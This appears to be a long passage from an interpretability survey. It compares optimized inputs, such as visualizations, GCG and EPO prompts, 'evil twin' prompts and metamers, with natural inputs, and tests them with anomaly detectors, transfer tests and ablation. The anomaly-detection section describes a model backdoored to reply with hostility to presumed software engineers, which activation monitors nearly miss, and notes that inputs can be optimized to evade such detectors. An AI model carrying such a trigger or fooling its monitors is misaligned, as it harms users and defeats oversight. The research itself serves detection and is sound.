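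### Scores for unusual activations

Anomaly detectors use another kind of baseline, a description of normal activations built from many trusted inputs. They score each new input by how far its activations depart from this baseline, without needing a second input for comparison.

A simple score of this kind checks each neuron separately. The training data and the weights limit the range of activations a neuron normally produces, and *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, 2026) treats activations outside that range as a sign of an anomaly. Feature visualizations that drive units far above their natural maximum should therefore score as anomalous.

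An input can also be unusual because of its combination of activations. The standard score for this is the Mahalanobis distance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives the recipe: fit a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to examples of normal behaviour, then score a new example $x$ by

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Two units might each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. If both activations are 2, their Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 2.1. If one is 2 and the other is −2, the distance is about 8.9, although each unit is still within its normal range. An attack through interference would use combinations that are rare in natural data, so this distance could catch inputs that a check on single units would miss.

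*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fitted Gaussians to language models' activations to find linguistic anomalies at each layer. Recent work applies the same method to models that can produce an answer in more than one way, which is closer to the question of shared mechanisms.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and by a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted anomaly detectors only to easy questions with the first set of names, then tested them on hard questions with both sets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama.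 Performance varied widely between tasks, and no detector worked for all models and tasks. On Llama, the mean over all detectors was at least 0.89 for every arithmetic task but 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text, although the model had learned the faulty rule there.

An earlier version of the data used only one name for each kind of behaviour, so detectors could succeed by recognizing the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection improved on only one task. On the others it stayed the same or got worse, often by a lot. Similarly, a detector for optimized inputs might flag the odd tokens in a prompt without revealing anything about the computation behind the answer.

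Johnston and colleagues also tried scores based on each attention head's estimated effect on the answer. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for another score computed from the same activations, but only at 0.60 with those for an effect-based score. The effect-based scores were worse overall, but they sometimes beat chance where the activation-based ones did not. Which units are active is related to which units affect the answer, but the two can differ considerably.

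In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B to give a hostile reply whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The model behaved as trained at least 97% of the time, but the Mahalanobis distance of its activations separated the software-engineer prompts from the others with an AUROC of only 0.55, barely better than chance. An abnormal mechanism can therefore produce activations that score as normal, even when nobody has tried to hide it. An input can also be optimized to score as normal while reaching its target.

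Their own method compares losses instead of activations. It makes many copies of the network with slightly altered weights and records each input's loss on every copy. The loss measures how poorly the copy predicts the network's original answer. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation with trusted inputs suggests a different mechanism. The method's AUROC on the software-engineer prompts was 0.98. It should also be less sensitive to irrelevant activity, because altering weights that feed a channel with no influence on the answer leaves the loss unchanged.

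Keenan and colleagues also tried it on optimized images, using a classifier for small photographs. They mapped ordinary photographs and adversarial examples in two dimensions, placing inputs with correlated losses close together. The images grouped mainly by class, but within each class the adversarial examples formed their own clusters. This would fit a mechanism that optimized and natural images only partly share. Keenan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

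## Comparing optimized inputs with the natural examples that activate the same feature

Similarity scores for a whole layer don't show which property a unit detects. To find out, researchers usually compare an optimized input with the natural inputs that activate the unit most strongly and look for a shared property. If they find one, the optimized and natural inputs probably engage at least part of the same mechanism. If they don't, either kind of input may be misleading, and researchers have found cases of each.

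### Causes and what accompanies them

Olah and colleagues defend optimized inputs by arguing that optimization separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them. In one of their examples, the photographs that most strongly activate a unit show clouds against the sky, so a viewer might think the unit detects clouds or sky. The optimized image shows a fluffy texture, and the unit also responds to other fluffy things, including ropes.

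Optimization leaves out the sky because the gradient changes a pixel only if the change affects the activation. Photographs of clouds include the sky whether or not the unit uses it, so more of them would not help separate the unit's response to clouds from its response to sky.

The argument has a gap, though, because a search finds patterns that can make the unit respond, and these may differ from the patterns that make it respond in photographs. The fifty faint textures in the toy unit do activate it, but photographs almost never contain enough of them to matter. Optimization therefore removes irrelevant patterns that appear alongside the causes, but it may add causes that natural images don't contain.

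Olah and colleagues also note that natural examples are varied and cover the whole range of activations, while optimization usually gives one extreme case. One of their optimized images showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they rewarded the optimization for producing several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so the common element seemed to be fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The spoon is better evidence than another dog would have been, because it shows that the unit can respond to the texture when no dog is present.

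### When natural examples mislead

Natural examples can mislead even when they seem consistent. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can seem to represent one simple concept when it actually represents something far more complex. It also reports that combinations of neurons can produce the same illusion.

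Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the text, because common collections cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A neuron that responds to several things will seem to respond to only one if the collection doesn't contain the others.

BERT's geometry also contributes to misleading interpretations. For example, if a model places similar sentences close together, the sentences furthest in a given direction will tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

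A mismatch between an optimized prompt and the top natural examples is therefore weak evidence against the prompt, at least when the examples come from a single collection. But a search is also biased towards a narrow range of text. Thompson and colleagues cite the BERT result for both points. The text that activates a feature most may be missing from the data, and the prompts that activate it most may not represent how it normally works.

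### What people can predict

Researchers can compare optimized and natural inputs by measuring how well each helps people predict a unit's behaviour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten participants the images that activate a channel of Inception-V1 most and least. These reference images were either photographs or visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method. Participants then had to say which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

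Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with visualizations, and close to chance (50%) with no reference images. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with visualizations. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap widened to 91% versus 72%. Experts did no better than lay people, and the advantage of photographs also held for channels picked because their visualizations are easy to interpret.

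The result counts against the idea that visualizations activate these channels only through shortcuts. If they did, the images would not help people choose between photographs, and accuracy would be near 50%.

The ten-point gap is harder to interpret. Photographs may have an unfair advantage, since the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues answer that these explanations are mainly meant to describe how units behave on natural inputs. That is a fair defence of the test, but it also means that participants can do well by relying on things that often appear alongside the feature. A participant who mistook the fluffy unit for a sky detector could still choose correctly, because the photographs that activate it most tend to include sky. Visualizations may also be hard to read for reasons unrelated to mechanism, and a few participants found them exhausting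 to understand.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test in which recognizing things that often appear alongside a feature should help less. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One placement lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more, which requires knowing which part of the photograph matters.

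| Task | With visualizations | With photographs | With no reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the photograph that activates the channel (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| The same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| The same task with a single reference image | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose the less harmful patch (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

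Here photographs lost their advantage. This is what we would expect from Olah and colleagues' argument if part of that advantage came from things that often appear alongside what the channel detects. But visualizations did no better than photographs, although they are supposed to isolate what causes the channel to activate. Both were only a little better than simple rules that ignore the channel. One such rule, choosing the version whose patch covers the less varied part of the photograph, was right 63% of the time.

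The test may not be sensitive enough to show a difference. In one condition, Zimmermann and colleagues blurred everything in the reference photographs except the patch that mattered most to the channel. This nearly reveals the answer, yet accuracy stayed in the same range. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than participants recruited online. People did better when the two patches differed more in their effect on the activation, so part of the difficulty comes from the photographs.

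Both studies are several years old and cover one network and one visualization method. They support the modest conclusion that visualizations have something in common with the photographs that activate a channel but don't show what matters in a photograph any more clearly than other photographs do.

### Optimized prompts beside real text

For language models, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts for their "example" neuron with the 64 passages they found in the Pile that activated it most. The prompts activated the neuron more than equally fluent real text did, but the prompts with the highest activations still contained phrases related to examples.

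Some of the prompts combine such phrases in ways that real text doesn't. In a summary of their work, Thompson and colleagues write that the neuron responds strongly to "f. example", "f.ex." and "i.e", and even more strongly to "example f.ie.", which the model has probably never seen in training.

The phrases don't account for all of the difference, however. The fluent prompt about programming to a frequency and the garbled one that begins with "Longlowball" both end in "so for example", but the neuron's activation is 38% higher on the garbled one. The extra activation must come from the text before the phrase, possibly from percentages. Of the 14 prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for this neuron, four contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign, including the two with the highest activations. They don't comment on this pattern, and it may be a coincidence, since they chose the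 prompts from sixty runs. Someone could check by comparing the neuron's activation on "for example" in ordinary sentences with and without a percentage.

For another neuron, number 1000 in layer 3, the strongest natural example has an activation of 4.6, and EPO exceeded that. The prompts suggest that the neuron responds to words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", to numbered list items and to "depending", but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these have in common. Without knowing what the natural examples share, we can't tell whether the higher activations come from more of that property or from something else.

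### Sparse autoencoder latents

SAE latents should be easier to compare, since each is meant to represent one concept. ContextBench, the benchmark that Graham and colleagues built, contains 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its win rates cover only the 102 from Gemma. For each latent, they took the strongest examples from a training corpus, which the public website Neuronpedia collects, and checked whether each method's prompts could beat them:

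| Method | Latents on which it beats the corpus examples, by peak activation | The same, by average activation over the text |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 67% |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 58% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 50% |
| GCG | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, shown the corpus examples and a description of the latent | 17% | 26% |

The table includes only texts within the benchmark's fluency range. For the average-activation column, Graham and colleagues also optimized the prompts for average activation. These prompts lead the corpus examples by much less, even though Neuronpedia had selected those examples for their peak activations and their averages are often low. Much of the advantage of optimized prompts therefore comes from reaching a high activation at one token.

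The typical size of the lead is uncertain. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the highest one among the latent's corpus examples, and on this scale the three EPO methods averaged between 3.1 and 3.8. No corpus example should score above 1, but one scored 35, so the scale is wrong for at least some latents. This doesn't affect the win rates, because both activations in each comparison are divided by the same number. The fluency filter might affect them, since it removed about a fifth of the corpus texts and may have removed the strongest one for some latents.

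The corpus examples for one latent suggest that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts, which mention famous people from the past, activated it more strongly. The natural explanation is that the latent represents fame in general and that its top examples reflect the people mentioned most often in the corpus, as in the BERT illusion. But the latent might also respond to something that tends to come with past celebrities, such as a formal, biographical style.

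For the other latent, Neuronpedia's automatic description was misleading, because the latent mostly responds to the number "1". EPO found specific inputs with high activations, which corrected the description by narrowing it. GPT-4o followed the original description and failed to activate the latent strongly. This is also evidence against the description, because a description is probably wrong if text that fits it doesn't activate the latent.

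### What a higher activation means

An optimized input can activate a feature more strongly than every natural example without using a different mechanism. Suppose a feature's activation rises by 1 for each of three phrases, and each phrase occurs independently in one of every 10,000 twelve-token passages. A collection of 500 million tokens contains about 42 million such passages. About one of them should contain two of the phrases, and the chance that any contains all three is about 1 in 24,000. The strongest natural example will therefore almost certainly reach an activation of 2 at most, while an optimized input containing all three phrases reaches 3.

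In the toy unit with fifty textures, a shortcut also produced a higher activation than the photograph did. An optimized input can beat the corpus in either case, so the 95–97% win rates don't show how often the searches found shortcuts. Another ContextBench result is weak evidence for combinations like the three phrases. The EPO methods gained more on latents that respond to a wide vocabulary than on those that respond to a single word. A wide vocabulary gives a search more natural material to combine, but it also creates more opportunities for interference.

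There are at least three explanations for a high activation, and new natural text can help to distinguish them:

| Explanation | What new natural text should show | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is broader than the top examples suggested | Ordinary text with the newly suggested property activates the latent about as strongly as the old examples do | Famous people from the past |
| The input is an extreme case of the known property | Parts of the input activate the latent on their own, and activation rises as ordinary text contains more of them | "i.e." together with "for example" |
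| The latent responds without its property | Neither the parts of the input nor ordinary text with the same meaning activates the latent much | A prompt that works through interference |

Testing the celebrity latent would require sentences about famous people from the past, collected without looking at their activations. Choosing them by activation would repeat the BERT mistake. The test would also need controls, such as sentences about obscure people from the same period, in case the latent responds to old names or to biographies. If the sentences about famous people activate it and the ones about obscure people don't, the broader reading is right.

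Rewording an optimized prompt is a limited test of whether a latent depends on a quirk of that prompt. If the activation disappears, a quirk may be the reason, but a latent that correctly detects the digit "1" would also stop responding if "1" were changed to "one". Graham and colleagues make a related point about searches that use a text's wording and not its meaning. A strong response to certain words is a fact about the latent, so the shortcut can be informative. Whether the latent is responding "without its property" depends on whether we named the property correctly, which we can check by testing whether the same words activate it in natural text.

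The natural text should include examples from the middle of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues mention the concern that maximally activating images may miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum, and the top natural examples can miss them too. The "example" neuron responds to many other prompts with activations up to 5. A strange prompt might therefore combine several things that each activate the neuron weakly in ordinary text. Someone who compared that prompt with only the 64 strongest examples would wrongly conclude that it had no natural counterpart.

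## Tests of whether optimized inputs carry over to other models and tasks

Comparing an optimized input with natural examples works only if someone can recognize what they have in common. Another approach is to test the input on a network that wasn't used to optimize it. An input that contains the natural property should work on any network that has learned that property, while one that relies on a peculiarity of one network's weights should fail on others. Similarly, a text that only triggers one particular output should be useless for other tasks.

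This test could clearly distinguish interference from the true feature in the earlier example, where twenty chosen features gave twice the true feature's signal. If a second network stores the same features in its own random directions, those twenty are an arbitrary set, and their signal shrinks to about 0.14, positive or negative, while the true feature still gives 1.

### Garbled prompts that imitate natural ones

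Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, ran this test on language models. They start from an ordinary prompt $p^*$, such as "Describe the star formation process", and have a model write 100 documents in reply. A GCG search then looks for another prompt $p$ that makes those documents as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

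$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big],$$

where $P(d \mid p)$ is the probability of document $d$ after prompt $p$. The divergence is zero only if both prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of replies.

For a prompt about star formation, the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, shown the same documents and asked to guess the prompt, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. These values mean that a typical document is about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. The divergence rises whenever a prompt makes the model word its reply differently, so a low value shows that two prompts lead to the same text, not that they mean the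 same thing.

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues found 100 of these "evil twins" on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and gave them unchanged to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself. GPT-4 graded how faithfully each reply answered the original request. Vicuna-7B got the top grade on 71 prompts, Gemini Pro on 75 and GPT-4 on 62. Claude 3 Haiku got it on the fewest, 36, and every other model got it on at least 53. Some of these models are closely related (Vicuna-7B is a fine-tuned Llama 2), but Gemini Pro is not, so a quirk of Vicuna's weights can't fully explain the transfer.

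Optimized prompts may carry over to other models simply because they contain readable keywords. The optimized twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and the twin of a request about a car-sharing platform contains "data model for a driver". A model could answer by using those words and ignoring the rest. The keywords may be left over from GPT-4's readable guesses, which were the starting point for the searches in the transfer test. The strange tokens do matter to the model on which the search ran, since replacing one token usually changes a twin's output more than a natural prompt's. But without a control that keeps the keywords and scrambles the rest, we can't tell whether the strange tokens also affect other models.

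Searches on different model families may also find different kinds of solution. For Pythia models, shuffling the tokens changed the effect of natural prompts more than the effect of their optimized twins in nearly every pair. For a Mistral model, shuffling affected the twins more in about three quarters of pairs. The Pythia searches started from arbitrary tokens and the Mistral searches from GPT-4's guesses, which might explain some of this difference.

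An optimized prompt can also elicit a reply similar to the original prompt's while producing different activations. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) made such prompts for 17 open models and trained simple classifiers to distinguish them from the originals using a few activations at the last token. These classifiers were highly accurate. Classifiers trained to distinguish natural prompts from randomly generated ones stayed near chance, so the high accuracy doesn't seem to come only from the optimized prompts being unusual.

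### Strings that a model can translate back

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of control that the evil twins lacked. Its search shuffles the words of a natural sentence, inserts exclamation marks, and then replaces tokens one at a time. It keeps the changes that make the original sentence most probable when a model has to translate the string into natural language, adding up the scores from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. A sentence about a girl who collected starfish became a string containing "algebra dinner! absolutely 7".

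The test then uses these strings in a different task, where the model receives a string as background information and answers a plain-English question about it. One set of questions covers 100 invented facts about companies and people that don't exist, so the model can't answer from memory. The other consists of 100 easy school maths problems, which can't be answered by copying a keyword. The control is the string the search started from, the shuffled sentence with the inserted symbols.

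| Share of correct answers | Natural text | Shuffled text with symbols | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, two models used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts, five other models | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Maths problems, two models used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Maths problems, five other models | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The shuffled text shows how much a model can do with the original words alone, which is a lot for the invented facts. The optimized strings outperformed the shuffled text by 0.26 and 0.27 on the five other models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. On the maths problems, the optimized strings gave those models 62% of the accuracy they had with natural text, compared with 42% for the models used in the search. A shortcut specific to the search models would produce the opposite pattern. The advantage on maths problems shrank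 to 0.18 when the background and the question were in separate conversation turns, so it depends somewhat on the format.

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 instructions rewritten as such strings, with the answers left in normal language. Llama 3 70B scored 0.748 on a set of standard benchmarks after this training, compared with 0.760 after training on readable instructions and about 0.63 after training on random or empty ones. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.605 after training on either the strings or readable instructions and 0.582 after training on empty ones, so most of the benefit came from the answers.

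How do models process these strings? Duan and colleagues conclude that they filter out the noise and work out how the remaining keywords fit together. They give three main pieces of evidence:

- Deleting a token that also appears in the natural sentence usually changes the final activations more than deleting an added one.
- The activations for the optimized and natural versions become more similar as the model processes the question that follows.
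- Decoding the activations of intermediate layers into words sometimes gives fragments in a more natural order than the string has.

The deletion result is good evidence that the original words account for much of the effect. The growing similarity is weaker evidence. These models process text from left to right, so a question can't change the activations of the text before it. The comparison therefore presumably uses the latest token, where some convergence is inevitable because both versions now end with the same question. The decoded fragments are a few selected examples.

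None of this explains why the optimized strings beat the shuffled text, because a model could filter and rearrange keywords in both. The search may have put the words into a more helpful order or added tokens that carry some of the meaning. As a comparison, Duan and colleagues kept the 70% of tokens with the most influence and mixed in random ones. Four models scored between 0.16 and 0.28 on the maths problems with these mixtures, versus 0.41 to 0.75 with the optimized strings. But in the starfish example, this procedure dropped the number 14, which is needed to count the arms, so some of the low scores reflect missing facts.

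When Duan and colleagues barred the original words from the search and started without them, the results were much worse. The part of the strings that carries over to other models is therefore mostly ordinary vocabulary in an unusual arrangement, which makes its transfer unsurprising.

### Images matched to one network's activations

Images that start from noise have no such leftovers, and they carry over badly. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a natural image's activations at one stage of a network, then adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

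Metamers separate the four claims about shared mechanisms unusually well. A metamer has nearly the same activations as a natural image at one chosen stage of the network. Each stage of these networks depends only on the stages before it, so the later stages and the final class also match. Earlier stages generally don't match, so the metamer usually reaches the chosen stage by a different route.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as dog or airplane. People's accuracy was close to chance on metamers from the latest stages of ten vision networks, although each network classified its own metamers as reliably as the originals. Two networks trained to recognize spoken words gave the same result with sounds. Other networks also mostly failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of vision models, the metamers people recognized best were largely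 those other networks recognized best. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores certain differences between images that neither people nor other networks ignore.

Metamers produce activations at natural levels, unlike the inputs that activated the silent units in Geirhos and colleagues' work. An activation can therefore arise through an unusual upstream route without being extreme, and an anomaly detector at the matched stage should give a metamer a normal score.

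Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize. Feather and colleagues infer that this training removes some of the network's peculiarities. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognizable metamers. Penalizing abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels during the search for metamers also made them easier to recognize, though less so than adversarial training.

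The text and image results probably differ because of how the searches work. Feather and colleagues started from noise to avoid favouring any type of object, whereas Duan and colleagues started from the original words. An image search also has far more values to adjust than a text search. The poor results without the original words suggest that text searches that start with less information might also produce inputs that fail on other models.

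Boehm, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the peculiarities of individual networks by fitting each image to several networks in turn. With four convolutional networks, the late-stage metamers became recognizable. The classifiers they tested averaged about 0.42 accuracy on late-stage metamers, compared with usually less than 0.2 in earlier experiments. By contrast, a set of adversarially trained vision transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified.

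### Readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task

A useful control for transfer tests would be an input that improves a model's answers without describing the task. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such inputs. A language model writes instructions about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejects any that contain words related to the task. The search puts each instruction before a set of benchmark questions, keeps those that lead to the most correct answers, and writes variations on them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose instruction. The gains were smaller or absent for the two smallest models.

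Batorski and colleagues checked whether the prompts were disguised task descriptions by comparing the prompts' activations with those of the real task descriptions. On average, the prompts were about as similar to the task descriptions as random unrelated texts were, such as a note about restoring a lighthouse lens. Kervadec and colleagues had no such baseline for unrelated inputs when they compared human and machine prompts.

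The prompts found for one model, OLMo-3-7B, fail some transfer tests. The one found on medical questions scored 14.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while a prompt found on GSM8K itself scored 89.7%. But a sensible medical instruction might also do badly on arithmetic, so a related task is a fairer test. On MATH500, a harder set of maths problems, the GSM8K prompt scored 37.6%, almost matching the 38.7% from the prompt found on MATH500 itself. Transfer to a related task therefore doesn't show that a prompt works through its meaning.

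Transfer across models is harder to judge because the other models were much weaker. The GSM8K prompt scored 36.5% on Llama-3.2-1B, close to the 38.7% scored by the prompt found for that model. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, it scored 37.8%, well below the 53.2% scored by that model's own prompt.

Prompts optimized on a wider range of questions carry over to more tasks. Batorski and colleagues searched for a single prompt using questions pooled from all seven benchmarks. With that prompt, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.3%, as good as with a separate prompt for each benchmark. The researchers suggest that such prompts induce general habits of answering. Prompts made mostly of meaningless characters did about as well as the readable ones on a set of graduate-level science questions.

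### When networks share a shortcut

A shortcut can also carry over because both networks learned it. In the interference example, the spurious signal disappeared because the second network had arranged its features independently. If the overlaps in the two networks instead had a correlation of 0.5, the same twenty features would give an average signal of about 1.0 in the second network, as strong as the real feature's.

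Such similarity is plausible because the data influence the arrangement. In the small networks studied by Stevinson and colleagues, almost every successful attack carried over between separately trained networks once the data had pushed them towards the same arrangement. The data could also lead networks to share useful patterns that people can't see, which is the other explanation of adversarial examples.

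Language models may also share a weakness with rare tokens. Melamed, McCabe and Huang found that optimized prompts use tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts, and they suggest that models have learned too little about these tokens to handle them normally. Two models with the same vocabulary and similar training text could have learned the same tokens poorly.

Transfer is better evidence when the networks have less in common. Melamed and colleagues tested prompts across Pythia models of different sizes, and those found on larger models worked well on smaller ones. But Pythia models train on the same data in the same order, so this transfer is weak evidence about whether the prompts use a natural mechanism. A better test would use networks trained on different data, ideally data without the suspected shortcut.

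A failed transfer isn't conclusive either, because the second network may be weaker or may not have learned the feature. This matters most for activation maximization, where the target is a single unit or SAE latent that may have no counterpart in another model. The experiments in this section all compare replies, answers or classes, not the activation of one feature. To test a feature, someone could find a latent in a second model that responds to the same natural texts, then check whether prompts optimized for the original latent also activate it. The control would be natural texts that activate the original latent as strongly as the optimized prompts do, since even closely matched latents are unlikely to respond identically.

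## Causal tests: removing tokens and components

Transfer tests show whether an input works on another network, but not how it works on the original. Ablation tests the mechanism more directly, by removing tokens to find which parts of the input matter and removing components to find which parts of the network carry the signal.

### Removing tokens

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, removed tokens from machine-made prompts. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia and dropped the continuations that matched the real text too closely, because the model might have memorized them. For each remaining continuation, they used GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that makes the model write exactly the same words. This gave them 208 sets of a natural prompt, a machine-made prompt and a continuation. One machine-made prompt contains "pulls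 proper Ryan SP 184 critics" and ends in a quotation mark. The model continues it with a sentence calling a film a mess that is worth seeing, and it writes the same sentence after a natural prompt that names a film critic and also ends in a quotation mark.

The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed identical. This shortened 73.2% of the machine-made prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-words made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but 24.1% of the remaining ones. Some of the gibberish is therefore padding that the search adds because it has to fill ten token positions. The share of prompts they could shorten ranged from 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct to 86% for Pythia-12B.

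Rakotonirina and colleagues next replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303 but the median was only 15, so some tokens could be replaced with almost anything, though many could not. The last token almost never had a substitute. The paper calls the flexible tokens fillers, since the model needs a token in that position but which token it is hardly matters. The others are key tokens, whose few substitutes tend to have related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The model seems to have used stored information about those cities, as it would in an ordinary sentence.

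With the continuation visible, the researchers also marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. This gives some support to judging a prompt by its wording, although important words are easier to pick out when you already know the continuation.

Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the machine-made prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair that joins the prompt's last token to the continuation is about as common as pairs in natural text. This fits with the importance of the last token. It may also result from the goal of the search, because the easiest way to make a word likely is to end the prompt with a token that often comes before it. A search that targets a single neuron has no continuation, so its prompts need not show this pattern.

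Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on the natural prompts as a control, which is the most useful part of the study. They measured the effect of shuffling with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share.

| Test | Machine-made prompts | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before deletion | 10 tokens | 39 tokens |
| Prompts that they could shorten | 73.2% | over 99.5% |
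| Average number of tokens deleted | 2.6 | 23.8 |
| Match with the original continuation after shuffling all tokens (BLEU) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, with the last token left in place | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Natural prompts also contained key tokens and fillers, and their last token mattered even more. The researchers conclude that machine-made prompts work because of how language models process text in general.

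The deletion and replacement results support this conclusion, but the shuffling results add little because all the scores are so close to zero that they could hardly differ. Deletion also reduced many of the natural prompts to telegraphic lists of words. These are no longer natural text, so their success doesn't show that the complete sentences work through the same mechanism.

In 2023, Kervadec and colleagues found little overlap between the units that human and machine-made prompts activate, and suggested that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit. Those measurements are compatible with the group's newer results, because two prompts could depend on the same few key tokens while their fillers activate different units. The experiments also used different models and different kinds of prompt. In 2023 a single machine-made prompt had to work for every place name in a task, whereas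 in the newer experiments each prompt had to produce only one continuation.

One group of results suggests that natural and machine-made prompts use separate circuits, while the other suggests that they work by common principles. The experiments cannot show which interpretation is right, because one measured which units are active and the other measured which tokens matter. Settling the question would require disabling the components that natural prompts use and testing whether machine-made prompts still work.

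### Removing components

For a feature with activation $f(x)$ on input $x$, let $f(x; S)$ be its activation after someone ablates a set of components $S$. The share of the activation lost is

$$\ell(x, S) = 1 - \frac{f(x; S)}{f(x)}$$

A full test of whether optimized inputs use the natural route would go as follows.

1. Collect natural inputs that activate the feature, including some from the middle of its range, and keep half of them for testing. Pair each one with a near-copy that lacks the property.
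2. Find the natural circuit $S$ by activation patching from the near-copies. It consists of the earlier components with the largest effects on the feature's activation for most inputs.
3. Ablate $S$ and calculate the loss for the optimized inputs and for the natural inputs kept for testing.
4. Ablate a random set $S_r$ of the same size and calculate the loss again, because removing any part of a network does some damage.
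5. Find a circuit on one kind of natural input and ablate it on another kind. This shows how much natural inputs differ among themselves.
6. Swap the roles, so that the circuit comes from the optimized inputs and the test uses natural ones.
7. For the downstream effect, ablate the feature itself and record how the network's output changes.

The results of steps 3 and 4 combine into one score:

$$R = \frac{\ell(x_{\text{opt}}, S) - \ell(x_{\text{opt}}, S_r)}{\ell(x_{\text{nat}}, S) - \ell(x_{\text{nat}}, S_r)}$$

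If $R$ is near 1, the optimized input depends on the natural circuit as much as natural inputs do. If $R$ is near 0, the optimized input depends on that circuit no more than on random components.

The control in step 4 comes from Li and Subramani, who drew random components from outside the circuit and matched them to it in number and type. They also found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are much the same for every task, so a high $R$ at that scale might show only that both inputs use the model's general-purpose components. Ablating the circuit for an unrelated feature, as a further control, would reveal this.

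Circuits of individual neurons are more specific, with few neurons recurring from one example to the next. Still, ablating the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples lowered accuracy more than the random control did, by roughly half of the model's normal accuracy. A natural circuit of neurons can therefore be worth ablating even when most inputs also use many other neurons.

The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani used two methods, both of which estimate each component's effect from gradients or a similar backward signal. When both methods were applied to the same task, only 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. By the same measure, the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had 56% in common. If a comparison of optimized and natural inputs uses only one method, its result might therefore depend on that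 choice.

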